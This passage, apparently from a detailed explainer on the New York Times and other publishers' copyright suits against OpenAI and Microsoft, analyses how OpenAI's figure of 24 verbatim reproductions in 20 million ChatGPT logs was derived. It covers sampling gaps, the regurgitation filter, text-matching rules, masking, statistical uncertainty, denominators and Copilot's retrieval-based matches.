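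OpenAI answered the publishers' request for sanctions on 14 August 2026. It said they had based the request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* reports that OpenAI also accused them of trying to "rewrite history". At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order, which is well short of a finding that it had not.

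Replacing lost conversations keeps the sample at 20 million but does not restore what they contained. If the losses were unrelated to content, the substitutes are just as good and the rate of verbatim reproductions is unaffected. The publishers say the losses were related to content and left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages (retrieval). Their expert estimated the effect, but that estimate is not public either.

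This allegation is more serious than the general one about deletion, because a technical fault can easily affect one type of record more than others. For example, if the software that processed the logs failed on conversations with web pages attached, it would have removed many of the conversations in which ChatGPT had access to a publisher's article. The public filings do not show whether the error worked this way.

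### What the regurgitation filter does to the count

Even a perfect sample of conversations records only the output that ChatGPT's safeguards did not prevent. OpenAI describes several of these safeguards in its brief in the books cases. It removes repeated passages from the training data, adjusts the training process to discourage memorisation, and trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. As a last resort, it runs a filter that checks answers as the model writes them.

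OpenAI cannot compare every answer with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so it ran tests to find the passages its models were most likely to repeat and put those into a Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a list so that a computer can quickly check whether something is on it. For each passage, the software calculates several numbers from the exact text and marks the corresponding positions in a long row of bits. When the model produces new text, the software does the same calculation and looks up those positions. The text is very probably on the list if all of them are marked, and definitely not on it if any is unmarked.

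A filter like this recognises only the passages that OpenAI put into it. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI developed the filter through an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which searched its training data for their articles. They say OpenAI then kept the Times content that its models were likely to regurgitate and removed the rest, which matches OpenAI's description of how it filled the filter. If the plaintiffs are right, the articles that the expert searched for include ones that OpenAI had taken special care to block. A newspaper that never sued, and whose articles OpenAI never tested, may have had less protection, so the rate of 0.00012% is not a safe estimate for the press in general.

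For conversations after OpenAI switched the filter on, the logs reflect the combined effect of the model and the filter. They are the right evidence for a court that wants to know whether readers received free copies of articles, but a poor measure of how much the model has memorised. If the filter stops an answer partway through a memorised passage, the log might contain only the first few dozen words. OpenAI does not explain in its brief what happens to an answer when the filter finds a match.

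In that brief, OpenAI again does not say when it turned on the filter. The best clue is the 88 million older conversations, which predate the filter, according to Bloomberg Law. OpenAI had 78 million of them by June 2023, half a year into the period the sample covers. The sample therefore probably mixes unfiltered and filtered conversations, in proportions that depend on the selection method, which is unknown. If 10% of the sample came from before the filter and that part contained all 24 instances, the rate without the filter would be 24 in 2 million, or 0.0012%, ten times the rate OpenAI reports. The dates of the 24 conversations would help test this, but OpenAI does not give them in its memorandum.

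The older conversations could show what the models did without the filter, but they cannot replace the sample because, according to the News Plaintiffs, they contain no retrieval. For evidence about retrieval, the publishers have only the sample of 20 million logs and some further data that OpenAI produced on 28 May 2026. The public copy of the publishers' motion does not identify that further data.

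The books cases hint that verbatim reproduction was rarer in the older conversations, which does not favour the publishers. According to OpenAI, its expert found 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim passages from the authors' books in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00007%. The authors searched a larger, overlapping set of 108 million and found 31 instances, or 0.00003%. OpenAI does not say where the extra conversations came from, but the 20 million and the 88 million older ones add up to exactly 108 million. Even if all 31 instances were in the older conversations, the rate there would be 0.000035%, half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the newer sample. If the filter were the main reason for the low count, the rate should be higher in the older conversations.

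This comparison is imperfect because the two sides may have used different tests for a match, and people may ask for novels differently than they ask for news. OpenAI has also called such older collections incomplete and unrepresentative. Still, the comparison suggests that few users were obtaining long copied passages even when no filter blocked them.

### How much the missing conversations could change the rate

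The publishers had expected to find many more relevant conversations. Their expert estimated that these would make up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI's count of 24 is about an eighth of the lower number.

The broader meaning of "relevant" could explain most of the gap. If a sample contained several hundred close summaries or answers based on the publishers' web pages but only 24 verbatim copies, the expert's prediction and OpenAI's count would both be correct.

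The gap is much harder to explain by lost conversations alone. If two million conversations were replaced, as the publishers say, the 18 million that remain from the original list would contain about 22 of the 24 instances at the observed rate. For the original list to have contained 200 instances, the two million lost conversations would have had to contain 178, a rate about 75 times as high as in the rest. For it to have contained 1,200, the rate would have had to be almost 500 times as high.

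If the lost conversations contained copies at 100 times the observed rate, or 0.012%, there would be 240 instances among those two million. The total would be about 262, and the rate for the original 20 million would rise to about 0.0013%. OpenAI's figure would be too low by a factor of 11, a large error for a number it presents as undisputed, but the corrected rate would still be only one conversation in 76,000.

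The same method works for conversations that never reached the publishers' list. If *r* is the rate in the surviving conversations, *d* is the share of all conversations that are missing, and the missing ones contain copies *k* times as often, the true rate is *r*(1 + *d*(*k* − 1)). The table applies this to OpenAI's rate of 0.00012%. The values of *d* are examples, because the real share is not public.

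| Share of conversations missing | Copies twice as common in them | 10 times as common | 100 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.00012% | 0.00015% | 0.00048% |
| 10% | 0.00013% | 0.00023% | 0.0013% |
| 20% | 0.00014% | 0.00034% | 0.0025% |
| 50% | 0.00018% | 0.00066% | 0.0061% |

Only the most extreme case reaches the top of the range that the publishers' expert predicted. In that case, half of all conversations are missing, and copies are 100 times as common in those conversations as in the rest.

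Suppose 10% of conversations are missing because users deleted them. For copying to be 100 times as common in the deleted conversations as in the surviving ones, users must have deleted about 92% of the conversations in which ChatGPT copied an article. For a factor of ten, they must have deleted 53%. Wang's hypothetical user, who reads the Times through ChatGPT and erases the evidence on hearing of the lawsuit, may well exist, but a factor of 100 requires nine in ten people who received a copied passage to act like that user or have some other reason to delete those conversations in particular. Most people who receive a sentence or two of an old article probably don't know that it is a copy and have no reason to hide it. A factor of two or three seems more realistic, and would barely change the overall rate of copying.

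This reasoning about motives does not apply to the 731,402 conversations that OpenAI lost to a processing error, because users did not choose to remove them. If the error mostly affected conversations that used retrieval, copied text could have been far more common in the lost conversations than in the rest of the sample. But much of that text would have come from web pages ChatGPT had just fetched, so the loss would weaken the publishers' evidence about retrieval more than it would weaken OpenAI's claim that its models rarely repeat their training data.

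## How the logs were searched and what counts as verbatim

Counting verbatim copies in 20 million conversations requires software with a rule for deciding when two texts match. The rule sets how many words in a row count as a copy and whether one changed word or masked name breaks the match. In their public memorandum, OpenAI's lawyers do not state the rule their expert used. But searches of this type mostly follow the same steps, which show what choices the expert faced and how each could raise or lower the count.

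### How a text-matching search works

In its brief in the books cases, OpenAI (2026) says its expert searched 95 million ChatGPT answers from the 20 million logs. Comparing each answer with each of the 10.8 million asserted works would take about a quadrillion comparisons, so a searcher would normally build an index of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, instead. For 16-word runs, the computer records words 1 to 16 of an article, then words 2 to 17, and so on. A 600-word article contains 585 such runs, so 10.8 million articles of that length contain about 6.3 billion. The computer then cuts every answer into 16-word runs and looks each one up in the index. If an answer shares 20 consecutive words with an article, five overlapping runs match, and the software joins them into one passage.

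An index like this finds only exact matches. A "fuzzy" search also finds similar strings of words, but it requires more computing and returns more false hits. The News Plaintiffs quote a May 2025 declaration in which Vincent Monaco said that OpenAI would have to build a custom system to run either type of search over a large set of logs. They call his statement false. Five months later, OpenAI itself was proposing n-gram matching.

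Before comparing texts, the searcher normalises them, typically by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and formatting. A search can miss real copies if the texts are normalised too little. For example, "10 percent" in an article does not match "10%" in an answer. Scanning errors in old newspapers also cause missed copies, and two-thirds of the Times's asserted works date from before 1981. But too much normalisation can make different texts match. The asserted works include a list of Colorado snow totals from October 2023 and a page of sports results from 1941. If the searcher strips out the numbers, the totals from one snowstorm can match the totals from another.

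The searcher also has to choose how many consecutive matching words count as verbatim. A low minimum picks up stock phrases. For example, a 16-word minimum would count "spoke on the condition of anonymity because he was not authorized to speak publicly about the matter" as a copy, although reporters have written those 17 words, or something close to them, many times. Raising the minimum to 30 words would exclude that phrase, but would also miss most cases in which ChatGPT copied a single sentence, because many newspaper sentences have fewer than 30 words.

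The minimum match length can be lower if stock phrases are removed separately. One way to remove them is to discard any run of words that also appears in many unrelated texts. OpenAI gives the opening of the Gettysburg Address as an example of a passage that models learn because it appears so often in the training data. A match with that passage should not be credited to a newspaper that quoted it. But the same filter can discard real copies of Times text. A famous paragraph from a Times investigation may also appear on hundreds of websites, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

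Newspapers quote speeches, court rulings and press releases that they do not own, so a searcher may remove quoted text from the articles before comparing them with ChatGPT's answers. Removing quoted text from the answers as well would be a mistake, because it would delete clear cases of copying, such as when a user asks how a Times article begins and ChatGPT gives the first two sentences in quotation marks.

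Users also paste articles into ChatGPT and ask it to summarise, translate or correct them. If an answer repeats text the user pasted, the match is not evidence that the model memorised the article. The searcher should therefore compare each hit with the user's earlier messages and count only the text the user did not supply. Dropping every conversation in which the user pasted part of an article would remove the cases in which regurgitation is most likely, because a pasted opening gives the model something to continue.

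A person then has to read the remaining hits. Some will be agency stories that several newspapers printed, and others will come from web pages that ChatGPT had just fetched. Honest reviewers can disagree about these. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes one such review, which OpenAI uses to answer a separate claim about removed copyright notices. The first reports by the parties' experts listed 68 alleged regurgitations from a set of 108 million conversations. An OpenAI expert read each one and judged that users could easily have told where the text came from in 63 cases. If they could tell because they had pasted in part of the article, an overly strict filter for pasted text would have discarded some of those 63 passages.

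### The same passage under different rules

Several matching rules from the litigation are public. Microsoft's figures for Copilot use a run of 16 words for news articles and 30 for books. The publishers use other rules to show that OpenAI's training datasets contain their articles. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group seek judgment only on articles that share a run of 16 words with the defendants' copy and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in it. The publishers remove quotations and all characters other than letters before they compare the texts.

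Ziff Davis ignores word order and treats two texts as an exact match if at least 95% of the words in one also appear in the other. To identify a revised version of an article, it lowers that threshold to 80% but also requires a Jaccard similarity above 50%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined.

The effect of these rules is easiest to see on an example. Suppose that a newspaper had published this invented 40-word sentence:

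> The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Harlow Street ferry terminal after engineers found that salt water had eaten through eleven of its steel supports, leaving commuters on the east shore without a route to downtown for months.

ChatGPT might repeat it exactly. It might change one word, writing "rusted" for "eaten", or two words, writing "once" for "after" and "stranding" for "leaving". Or it might paraphrase lightly:

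On Tuesday the city council voted to close the Harlow Street ferry terminal. Engineers had found that salt water had eaten through eleven steel supports. Commuters on the east shore will have no route to downtown for months.

The table applies each rule to the sentence alone, as if it were the whole article.

| ChatGPT's version | Longest shared run | Three-word sequences shared | 16-word run | 30-word run | 80% of sequences and a 16-word run | Ziff Davis's rule for revised versions |
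|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 40 words | 38 of 38 | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| One word changed | 20 words | 35 of 38 (92%) | Match | No match | Match | Match |
| Two words changed | 13 words | 32 of 38 (84%) | No match | No match | No match | Match |
| Light paraphrase | 8 words | 19 of 38 (50%) | No match | No match | No match | Match |

Changing two words in a 40-word sentence can be enough to hide it from any rule that requires a run of 16 identical words. The other 38 words still match in order, and any editor would call the sentence copied. A fuzzy search that tolerated one change in every ten words would catch it. Searching for exact runs is easy to explain to a judge and rarely produces false matches when the runs are long, but it undercounts copying when a model makes small changes.

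Ziff Davis's rule has the opposite weakness and would produce many false hits in chat logs. It matches the light paraphrase, whose longest shared run is only eight words. That helps find an edited version of a whole article in a dataset, but two reporters who cover the same council vote will also use many of the same words, and so will a chatbot that learned the facts from another source.

The publishers' 80% rule also works badly for chat logs. A 600-word article contains 598 three-word sequences, so an answer that copies our 40-word sentence exactly contains only about 6% of them. If the rule were applied to whole articles, it would find almost nothing in ChatGPT's answers, even if the model had copied many sentences. The publishers chose the rule to select articles whose copying is so clear that Stein can rule on them without a trial. They leave the articles below their thresholds to a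 jury.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its expert's search

The public account of the search that produced the number 24 is one sentence in OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which cites paragraph 219 of the company's statement of undisputed facts. The lawyers do not state the minimum run of matching text that counted as verbatim, or explain how the expert treated quotations, stock phrases, pasted text or fetched web pages.

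They also do not say how many articles he searched for. They seem to mean all 10.8 million, but he used random samples of 710 and 19 articles in two other studies that the lawyers describe in their next paragraph. If he used a sample here too, the count for all 10.8 million would be higher.

OpenAI repeated the figure on 23 October 2026 in its opposition to the publishers' own motion. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the public version of that 37-page brief is redacted and the full version is under seal. The expert's threshold may be in a redacted passage or in his report, or the lawyers may have left it out of their briefs.

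In the books brief, OpenAI describes the 14 passages that its expert found as "verbatim or near-verbatim", but in the news cases it writes only "verbatim". This may be just a difference in drafting, in which case the 24 instances could include near copies, such as a version of the ferry sentence with two words changed. Or the expert may have applied a stricter rule to news and left out near copies that he would have counted for books.

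The expert probably accepted runs shorter than 30 words in the books search. Twelve of the 14 book passages were 32 words or fewer. If the minimum had been 30, all twelve would have been 30, 31 or 32 words long, which is unlikely. He may have used the same minimum for news, but OpenAI does not say so.

The low count may not be due to a strict rule for what counts as verbatim. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, and they had an incentive to choose rules that would catch as much copying as possible. Their results make it less likely that a looser rule would have raised the count from 24 to many thousands. But OpenAI did not disclose the publishers' rules, which weakens this evidence because readers cannot tell whether those experts were counting the same thing.

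### How long the copied passages were

OpenAI's lawyers call both a 29-word passage and a 43-word passage the longest, so the two figures probably come from separate analyses. The lawyers' citations to the statement of facts suggest that the 29-word passage comes from the analysis for the Times and the Daily News group, The Intercept and CIR, and the 43-word passage from the analysis for Ziff Davis. Paragraph 219 of the statement covers the OpenAI expert's search, paragraphs 220 to 222 cover the rates for the first set of publishers, and paragraph 223 gives the 29-word passage. Paragraph 224 covers the rate for Ziff Davis, and paragraph 225 gives the 43-word passage.

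Judging from this order, the publishers' experts seem to have found both passages, the 43-word one in the Ziff Davis analysis and the 29-word one in the analysis for CIR or one of the other plaintiffs. If so, OpenAI's memorandum does not give the lengths of the 24 instances that its own expert found. Those instances may include the same passages, since the experts were searching for many of the same articles, but the memorandum would not support describing the 24 as passages of up to 43 words.

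For books, OpenAI does give the lengths of the two longest passages its own expert found, 67 and 122 words. It also says that none of the 14 made up more than 0.017% of a book. That is hard to reconcile with the 122-word passage, which would be 0.017% of a book of about 718,000 words. *A Game of Thrones*, one of the longer novels in the case, has about 306,000 words by OpenAI's own figures. The percentage may leave out the longest passages, or someone may have misplaced a decimal point, since 0.17% would fit a novel of 72,000 words. Any error here does not affect the news count, but it is a reason to want the expert reports themselves and not only the lawyers' summaries.

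### How masking hides matches

OpenAI masks names and other identifying details in conversations before it searches them, but the publishers' articles still contain those names. A passage that ChatGPT copied word for word can therefore differ from the article after masking.

The problem was worst in the first production, which Wang found unusable. It had 19 billion redactions, which OpenAI called "intentionally robust" and Wang called "mind boggling". That averages about 200 for each of the 95 million answers and the prompt before it, although some may have been in other parts of the records.

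The News Plaintiffs say that even in the second version, OpenAI masked many details, including the plaintiffs' names and web domains. A search for "nytimes.com", the simplest way to find answers that cite the Times, would miss every answer in which OpenAI had masked the domain.

Masking also breaks up runs of matching words. Suppose ChatGPT copied the first 20 words of the ferry sentence, as far as "salt water had", and then continued with different wording. A search for runs of 16 words would find this passage. But if the redaction tool masks "Harlow", the tenth word, it leaves nine matching words before the mask and ten after, so the search misses the passage.

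A single masked word has this effect anywhere in the middle 12 words of a 20-word passage. With a 16-word rule, any copy of 32 words or more will still pass with one word masked, because at least 16 words remain on one side. An exact copy of the 40-word ferry sentence would pass even a 30-word test with "Harlow" masked, since exactly 30 words follow it. If the tool masked "Harlow Street", only 29 would follow, and the copy would fail.

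News stories often contain several names in a paragraph, so assuming only one mask is optimistic. The next table shows the chance that a copied passage still has 16 unmasked words in a row if a tool masks a given share of words at random.

| Share of words masked | 20-word passage | 29-word passage | 43-word passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 53% | 73% | 90% |
| 10% | 26% | 43% | 63% |
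| 20% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Real masking is not random because names cluster in some sentences and are absent from others, so the true losses could be larger or smaller than these. But the table shows why short passages are the most vulnerable, and the lengths OpenAI has disclosed suggest that most verbatim copies in the logs are short.

A searcher can reduce the problem by treating each mask as a wildcard that matches any word or name, or by running the articles through the same redaction tool so that the masks appear in both texts. Both methods work well when masks are rare, but when they are common, a run of 16 may contain only a handful of real words, and the search begins to match unrelated sentences. OpenAI's lawyers do not say whether the expert used either method, or whether he searched the December or January version of the logs. The 122-word book passage suggests that a long copy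 could survive the masking or that his method could detect copies despite it.

The low rates from the publishers' experts can't be used to check for this problem, because those experts also had to work from logs that OpenAI had masked. Masking that hid a copied passage from one side's software could easily have hidden it from the other's.

With exact matching, masking can lower the count of 24 but cannot raise it. The size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI could measure it by repeating the search on the original conversations, which it holds. It could also insert passages from known articles into a set of logs, mask the logs with the same tool, and count how many passages the search still finds. Its lawyers report neither test in their memorandum.

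## Turning 24 matches into a rate

OpenAI's percentage comes from dividing 24 instances by 20 million conversations, which gives 0.00012%, or 1.2 per million. That is one conversation in about 833,000 if each instance occurred in a different conversation.

### How much of the count is chance

Another 20 million conversations, drawn in the same way, would probably not contain exactly 24 instances. Statisticians usually estimate how much a rare count would vary between samples by treating it as a Poisson variable. The Poisson distribution describes how many times something happens when it has a huge number of opportunities, each with a tiny probability, and one occurrence does not make another more likely. If samples of this size contain λ instances on average, the probability of finding exactly *k* is λ^*k* *e*^(−λ)/*k*!, and the standard deviation is the square root of λ. With an average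 of 24, the standard deviation is about 4.9, and about 8% of samples would contain exactly 24 instances.

OpenAI has the count and needs to estimate the average from it. If the average were 15.4, a sample would contain 24 or more instances only 2.5% of the time. If it were 35.7, a sample would contain 24 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Averages between those values are reasonably compatible with the count, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36 instances per sample, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million conversations.

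This interval is wide for such a large sample because precision depends on the number of instances found, not the number of conversations searched. With 24 instances, the margin of error is about plus or minus 40%. At the same rate, the 120 million conversations that the publishers requested in July 2025 would have contained about 144 instances, reducing the margin to 16%. Their earlier proposal of 1.4 billion would have reduced it to 5%. But it is hard to think of an argument in the case that would depend on whether the rate was 0.8 or 1.8 per million, so the loss of precision from the smaller sample mattered little to the parties.

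Chance also cannot explain the gap between the count of 24 and the publishers' forecast of 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations. If the true average were 200, a count of 24 would be more than 12 standard deviations below it.

The interval assumes that the instances are independent, but they may not be, because OpenAI counts "instances" rather than conversations. A user who pastes in the openings of several articles might get several copied passages in one conversation. If the 24 instances came in 12 pairs, each from a single conversation, only one conversation in 1.7 million would contain any, and the interval for the number of instances would widen to about 12 to 42.

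More importantly, the interval of 0.8 to 1.8 per million accounts only for chance. The true rate could fall outside it if the sample left out conversations that contained copies, or if the search missed copies because of masked names or a strict matching rule. For example, if the search found only half of the copies, the sample contained about 48, or 2.4 per million.

OpenAI makes a similar mistake in its books brief. It found 14 instances and tells the court that "at most, 0.00007%" of conversations repeated text from the authors' books. That figure is an estimate rather than a maximum, because the 95% interval for a count of 14 runs from about 8 to 23, and chance alone would allow a rate of almost 0.00012%.

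### The rates from the publishers' experts

OpenAI also reports four rates from its opponents' experts but does not give the counts or the numbers of conversations used to calculate them. The next table shows how many instances each rate would imply in the sample of 20 million and in the larger set of 108 million.

| Publisher | Rate reported by OpenAI | Implied instances in 20 million | Implied instances in 108 million |
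|---|---|---|---|
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The Intercept's expert's rate of 0.000002% would mean 0.4 of an instance in 20 million conversations, which is impossible. A single instance would round to that rate only in a collection of at least 40 million conversations. Two instances in 108 million do round to it, and nine in 108 million round to the CIR's 0.000008%, so these two experts probably searched the larger collection.

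Another possibility is that they counted answers instead of conversations. The 20 million logs contain 95 million answers, and two or eight instances in 95 million would also round to the reported rates. In that case, the rates per conversation would be nearly five times as high as the ones OpenAI quotes, though still very low.

The rate for the Times and the Daily News group fits the 20 million sample, where it corresponds to 22 instances. It does not fit the larger collection, where it would require at least 114 instances, but OpenAI says in the same memorandum that the parties' opening expert reports identified only 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations. The rate for Ziff Davis fits either collection.

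If this reconstruction is right, OpenAI's list mixes rates from different sets of conversations. The rate for the Times and the Daily News group would then describe only the sample of 20 million logs, and OpenAI's memorandum would give no rate for those newspapers in the older conversations, which predate the regurgitation filter.

The four rates also measure different things. Each publisher's rate covers only its own articles, while OpenAI's expert searched for the works of all five plaintiffs. The Intercept's rate may be low because it has published far fewer articles than the Times, which accounts for more than half of the asserted works. Later in the memorandum, OpenAI argues that the experts found rates "ranging from 0.000002% to 0.00011%". The lower figure makes copying seem rarer than any expert found it to be for the plaintiffs as a group.

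The four rates must be added together for a fair comparison with OpenAI's figure. Their sum is 0.00014%, or 28 instances per 20 million conversations. That is slightly more than the 24 that OpenAI's expert found, and the difference is well within the range that chance would produce. The total is rough because the experts may have used different collections and different rules for a match, and two of them may have counted the same agency story.

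The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's expert did not miss a large number of copies that his opponents could find, but it cannot reveal faults in the sample, because both sides searched the same one.

### The 68 alleged passages and the rate for books

Dividing 68 by 108 million gives 0.00006%, or one alleged passage in 1.6 million conversations. That is about half of OpenAI's headline rate, but it probably isn't meaningful. If the expert for the Times and the Daily News group searched only the 20 million sample, the count omits any copying of those newspapers' articles in the other 88 million conversations, so dividing by all 108 million makes copying look rarer than it was.

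It is also unclear what the 68 passages are. OpenAI refers to "the parties' opening expert reports", which could include its own expert's report, and some passages might appear in more than one report. The reconstructed counts for the publishers are 22, 4, 9 and 2, which add up to 37, if Ziff Davis's expert used the 20 million sample. The remaining 31 equals the number of instances that the book authors found in their own search of 108 million conversations. OpenAI supports its news and books motions with a single statement of facts, so the 68 may include both books and news. The match could easily be a coincidence, because rounding alone could shift the total of 37 by two in either direction. But if the other 31 passages are from books, the publishers' experts identified only about 37 passages from news articles.

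The number may also have grown since those reports. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs wrote that they intended to submit a supplemental expert report.

For books, the paper reports about 0.3 instances per million conversations, lower than the 0.7 that OpenAI's expert found. OpenAI says the paper used "a different methodology" and a different sample that partly overlapped with its own.

The counts of 24 for news and 14 for books do not show that ChatGPT repeats news more often than books. Two counts this small can differ by ten through chance alone, and the two searches covered very different amounts of text. OpenAI's expert looked for 212 books and found one instance for every 15 of them. For news, there was one instance for every 450,000 asserted works. A typical book is perhaps 150 times as long as a typical article, but that accounts for only a small part of the difference. Many of the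 books are bestsellers that people quote widely online, whereas most of the articles are decades old, and few people are likely to have quoted or asked about them since.

### What to divide by

The rate depends far more on the choice of denominator than on chance. OpenAI divides by all conversations, including those in which people asked ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet or translate an email. Most of these could never have produced a newspaper article, however much of the Times the model had memorised. Adding another 20 million spreadsheet conversations to the sample would halve the rate without changing how ChatGPT responds to requests for an article.

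The next table divides the same 24 instances by other totals. The totals for news and for article requests are assumptions because they are not in the filings.

| Denominator | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in the sample | 95 million | One in 4 million |
| All conversations | 20 million | One in 833,000 |
| Conversations seeking information, at 14% to 24% of the total | 2.8 to 4.8 million | One in 117,000 to 200,000 |
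| Conversations about news, if they are 2% of the total | 400,000 | One in 17,000 |
| Requests for an article's text, if they are one conversation in 10,000 | 2,000 | One in 83 |
| Requests for an article's text, if they are one conversation in 100,000 | 200 | One in 8 |

OpenAI did not choose the denominator that makes its rate look smallest. If it had divided by answers, it could have reported 0.000025%.

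In the dispute over producing the logs, the publishers cited the range of 14% to 24%, which comes from a September 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI (2025) replied that, even on the publishers' reading, up to 86% of the conversations were irrelevant. So both sides have accepted that most of the sample has nothing to do with news, but they disagree about how much of the rest does.

In November 2025, OpenAI resisted producing the full sample of conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of it was unrelated to the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's output. Ten months later, it included all of those conversations in the denominator when it calculated how rarely ChatGPT copies articles. A rate calculated this way mainly reflects how often people use ChatGPT for other things.

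The rate could be low because few users try to get the text of an article or because ChatGPT rarely reproduces it when they do. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which a user tries, and let *s* be the chance that ChatGPT then reproduces some of the text. If copying happens only in such conversations, the overall rate is *q* × *s*. A rate of 1.2 per million could mean that users try in one conversation in 10,000 and succeed in 1.2% of those, or that they try in one in 100,000 and succeed in 12%. It could also mean that they try in one in 1,000 and ChatGPT almost always refuses. OpenAI's safeguards would explain most of the low rate in the last case and much less of it in the second.

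The logs could show which of these is closest to the truth, but OpenAI reports the 24 instances and the publishers' rates without saying how many users asked for an article.

A publisher may prefer to divide by the number of articles. The 24 instances can involve at most 24 different articles, or one in 450,000 of the 10.8 million asserted works. PPC Land reports that the publishers' experts place 6.3 million of those works in the training data, which would raise the maximum to about one in 260,000. Both shares depend on how many conversations were searched, because searching twice as many would roughly double the instances while the number of articles stayed the same. They therefore measure how much of the archive turned up in this sample, rather than the share of articles that ChatGPT can reproduce.

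The best denominator depends on the claim. The total number of conversations is right for the claim that copying newspapers is a negligible part of what people do with ChatGPT. For the claim that ChatGPT won't give people articles when they ask, the denominator must be the number of people who asked.

### From the sample to all of ChatGPT

The sample of 20 million logs is a tiny fraction of what people have written to ChatGPT. Tobitt, a journalist at the trade publication Press Gazette, reported that OpenAI had stored tens of billions of logs. Multiplying OpenAI's rate by a larger number of conversations gives a rough estimate of how many verbatim reproductions they would contain.

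| Conversations | Instances at OpenAI's rate | 95% interval for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 24 | 15 to 36 |
| 1.4 billion | 1,700 | 1,100 to 2,500 |
| 10 billion | 12,000 | 7,700 to 18,000 |
| 60 billion | 72,000 | 46,000 to 107,000 |

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was storing 60 billion records. It has also said that users have "hundreds of millions" of conversations a month, which would add up to fewer than 30 billion in ChatGPT's first two and a half years. Either some of the records are not conversations or the monthly figure is too low, so 10 billion is a safer basis for an estimate than 60 billion.

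These totals assume that the sample resembles the larger body of conversations, including any that OpenAI deleted or replaced, and that the expert found all or nearly all the copies. They also assume that the rate was the same in periods the sample does not cover, which is doubtful for anything after November 2024, when the sample ends. OpenAI now counts over a billion users a week, who may use ChatGPT differently than people did in 2023, so an estimate made by multiplying the rate by today's traffic would have very little support.

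The totals also count instances of copied text, each of which may be a single sentence, rather than copied articles or readers who avoided paying. If instances averaged 30 words, 12,000 of them across 10 billion conversations would contain 360,000 words, as much text as 600 articles of 600 words each.

A rate of 0.00012% and a total of 12,000 instances express the same finding. The rate is low because people use ChatGPT for so many other purposes, and the total is high because so many people use it. OpenAI's lawyers will naturally quote the rate, but the publishers' lawyers could quote the total just as accurately. The total is more useful for estimating how much copied text reached users, though the rate better describes a typical conversation. Estimating lost sales would also require knowing how long the passages were and whether anyone read them instead of the original article.

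## Microsoft's Copilot logs and text taken from live web pages

Microsoft also gave the publishers conversations from its chatbot, Copilot. An expert for the publishers searched 8.2 million of these logs and found 59,545 that shared text with news articles, or one in 138. Most of that text probably came from web pages that Copilot had looked up while answering, rather than from text its model had memorised. ChatGPT can look up pages too, so it matters whether OpenAI's count of 24 includes text retrieved this way.

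### Three results from 8.2 million logs

Microsoft says it picked these logs "because they hit on keywords implicating use of News Plaintiffs' websites" (The Verge, *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*). Experts for three groups of plaintiffs then searched what appears to be the same set. In the table, "ground" is Microsoft's term for basing an answer on retrieved web pages.

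| Text compared with Copilot's answers | Expert hired by | Test | Matches | Share of 8.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 books | The book authors | 30 matching words | 24 responses, involving 10 books | 0.00029%, or one in 342,000 |
| News content used to ground answers | The news publishers | 16 shared words | 59,545 logs | 0.73%, or one in 138 |
| CIR's reporting | CIR | "Substantial overlap" | 51 instances | 0.00062%, or one in 161,000 |

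The book result agrees with Microsoft's own brief for the books cases. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), about a filing Microsoft made on 23 November, also reports no Copilot matches for the other 202 titles.

The two news results are less certain because they come from press accounts of Microsoft's filings. Abu-Fadel reports both and credits The Verge, which also gives the figure of 59,545, so the two articles count as one source. An AI system drafted Abu-Fadel's article, and Abu-Fadel edited it. Both numbers are best checked against Microsoft's brief in the news cases before anyone relies on them.

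Abu-Fadel writes that the 59,545 logs had "at least 16 words in common" with the news content. The words were almost certainly consecutive, though Abu-Fadel doesn't say so. Nearly any answer of a few paragraphs shares 16 scattered words with a news article, so a test that ignored word order would have matched most of the 8.2 million logs.

Microsoft describes what CIR's expert found as "substantial overlap" but gives no minimum length. CIR's 51 instances are far fewer than the 59,545, but CIR publishes much less than the other plaintiffs, and its expert may have required longer passages.

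The selection of the logs weakens the book result as evidence. If Microsoft chose conversations for their connection to news websites, it had no reason to expect many requests for novels among them. A low rate of book text in such a sample is poor evidence of how often Copilot repeats books when people ask about them. Some of the 24 responses may have come from news pages, since book reviews often quote a few sentences of the book. Microsoft calls all 24 regurgitation and does not mention the keywords when it gives the rate.

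### Why the news rate is 6,000 times ChatGPT's

The news rate of 0.73% is about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate of 0.00012%. The two searches differed in which conversations they covered, how much shared text they required and where that text came from, so the ratio doesn't measure how often Copilot copies news compared with ChatGPT.

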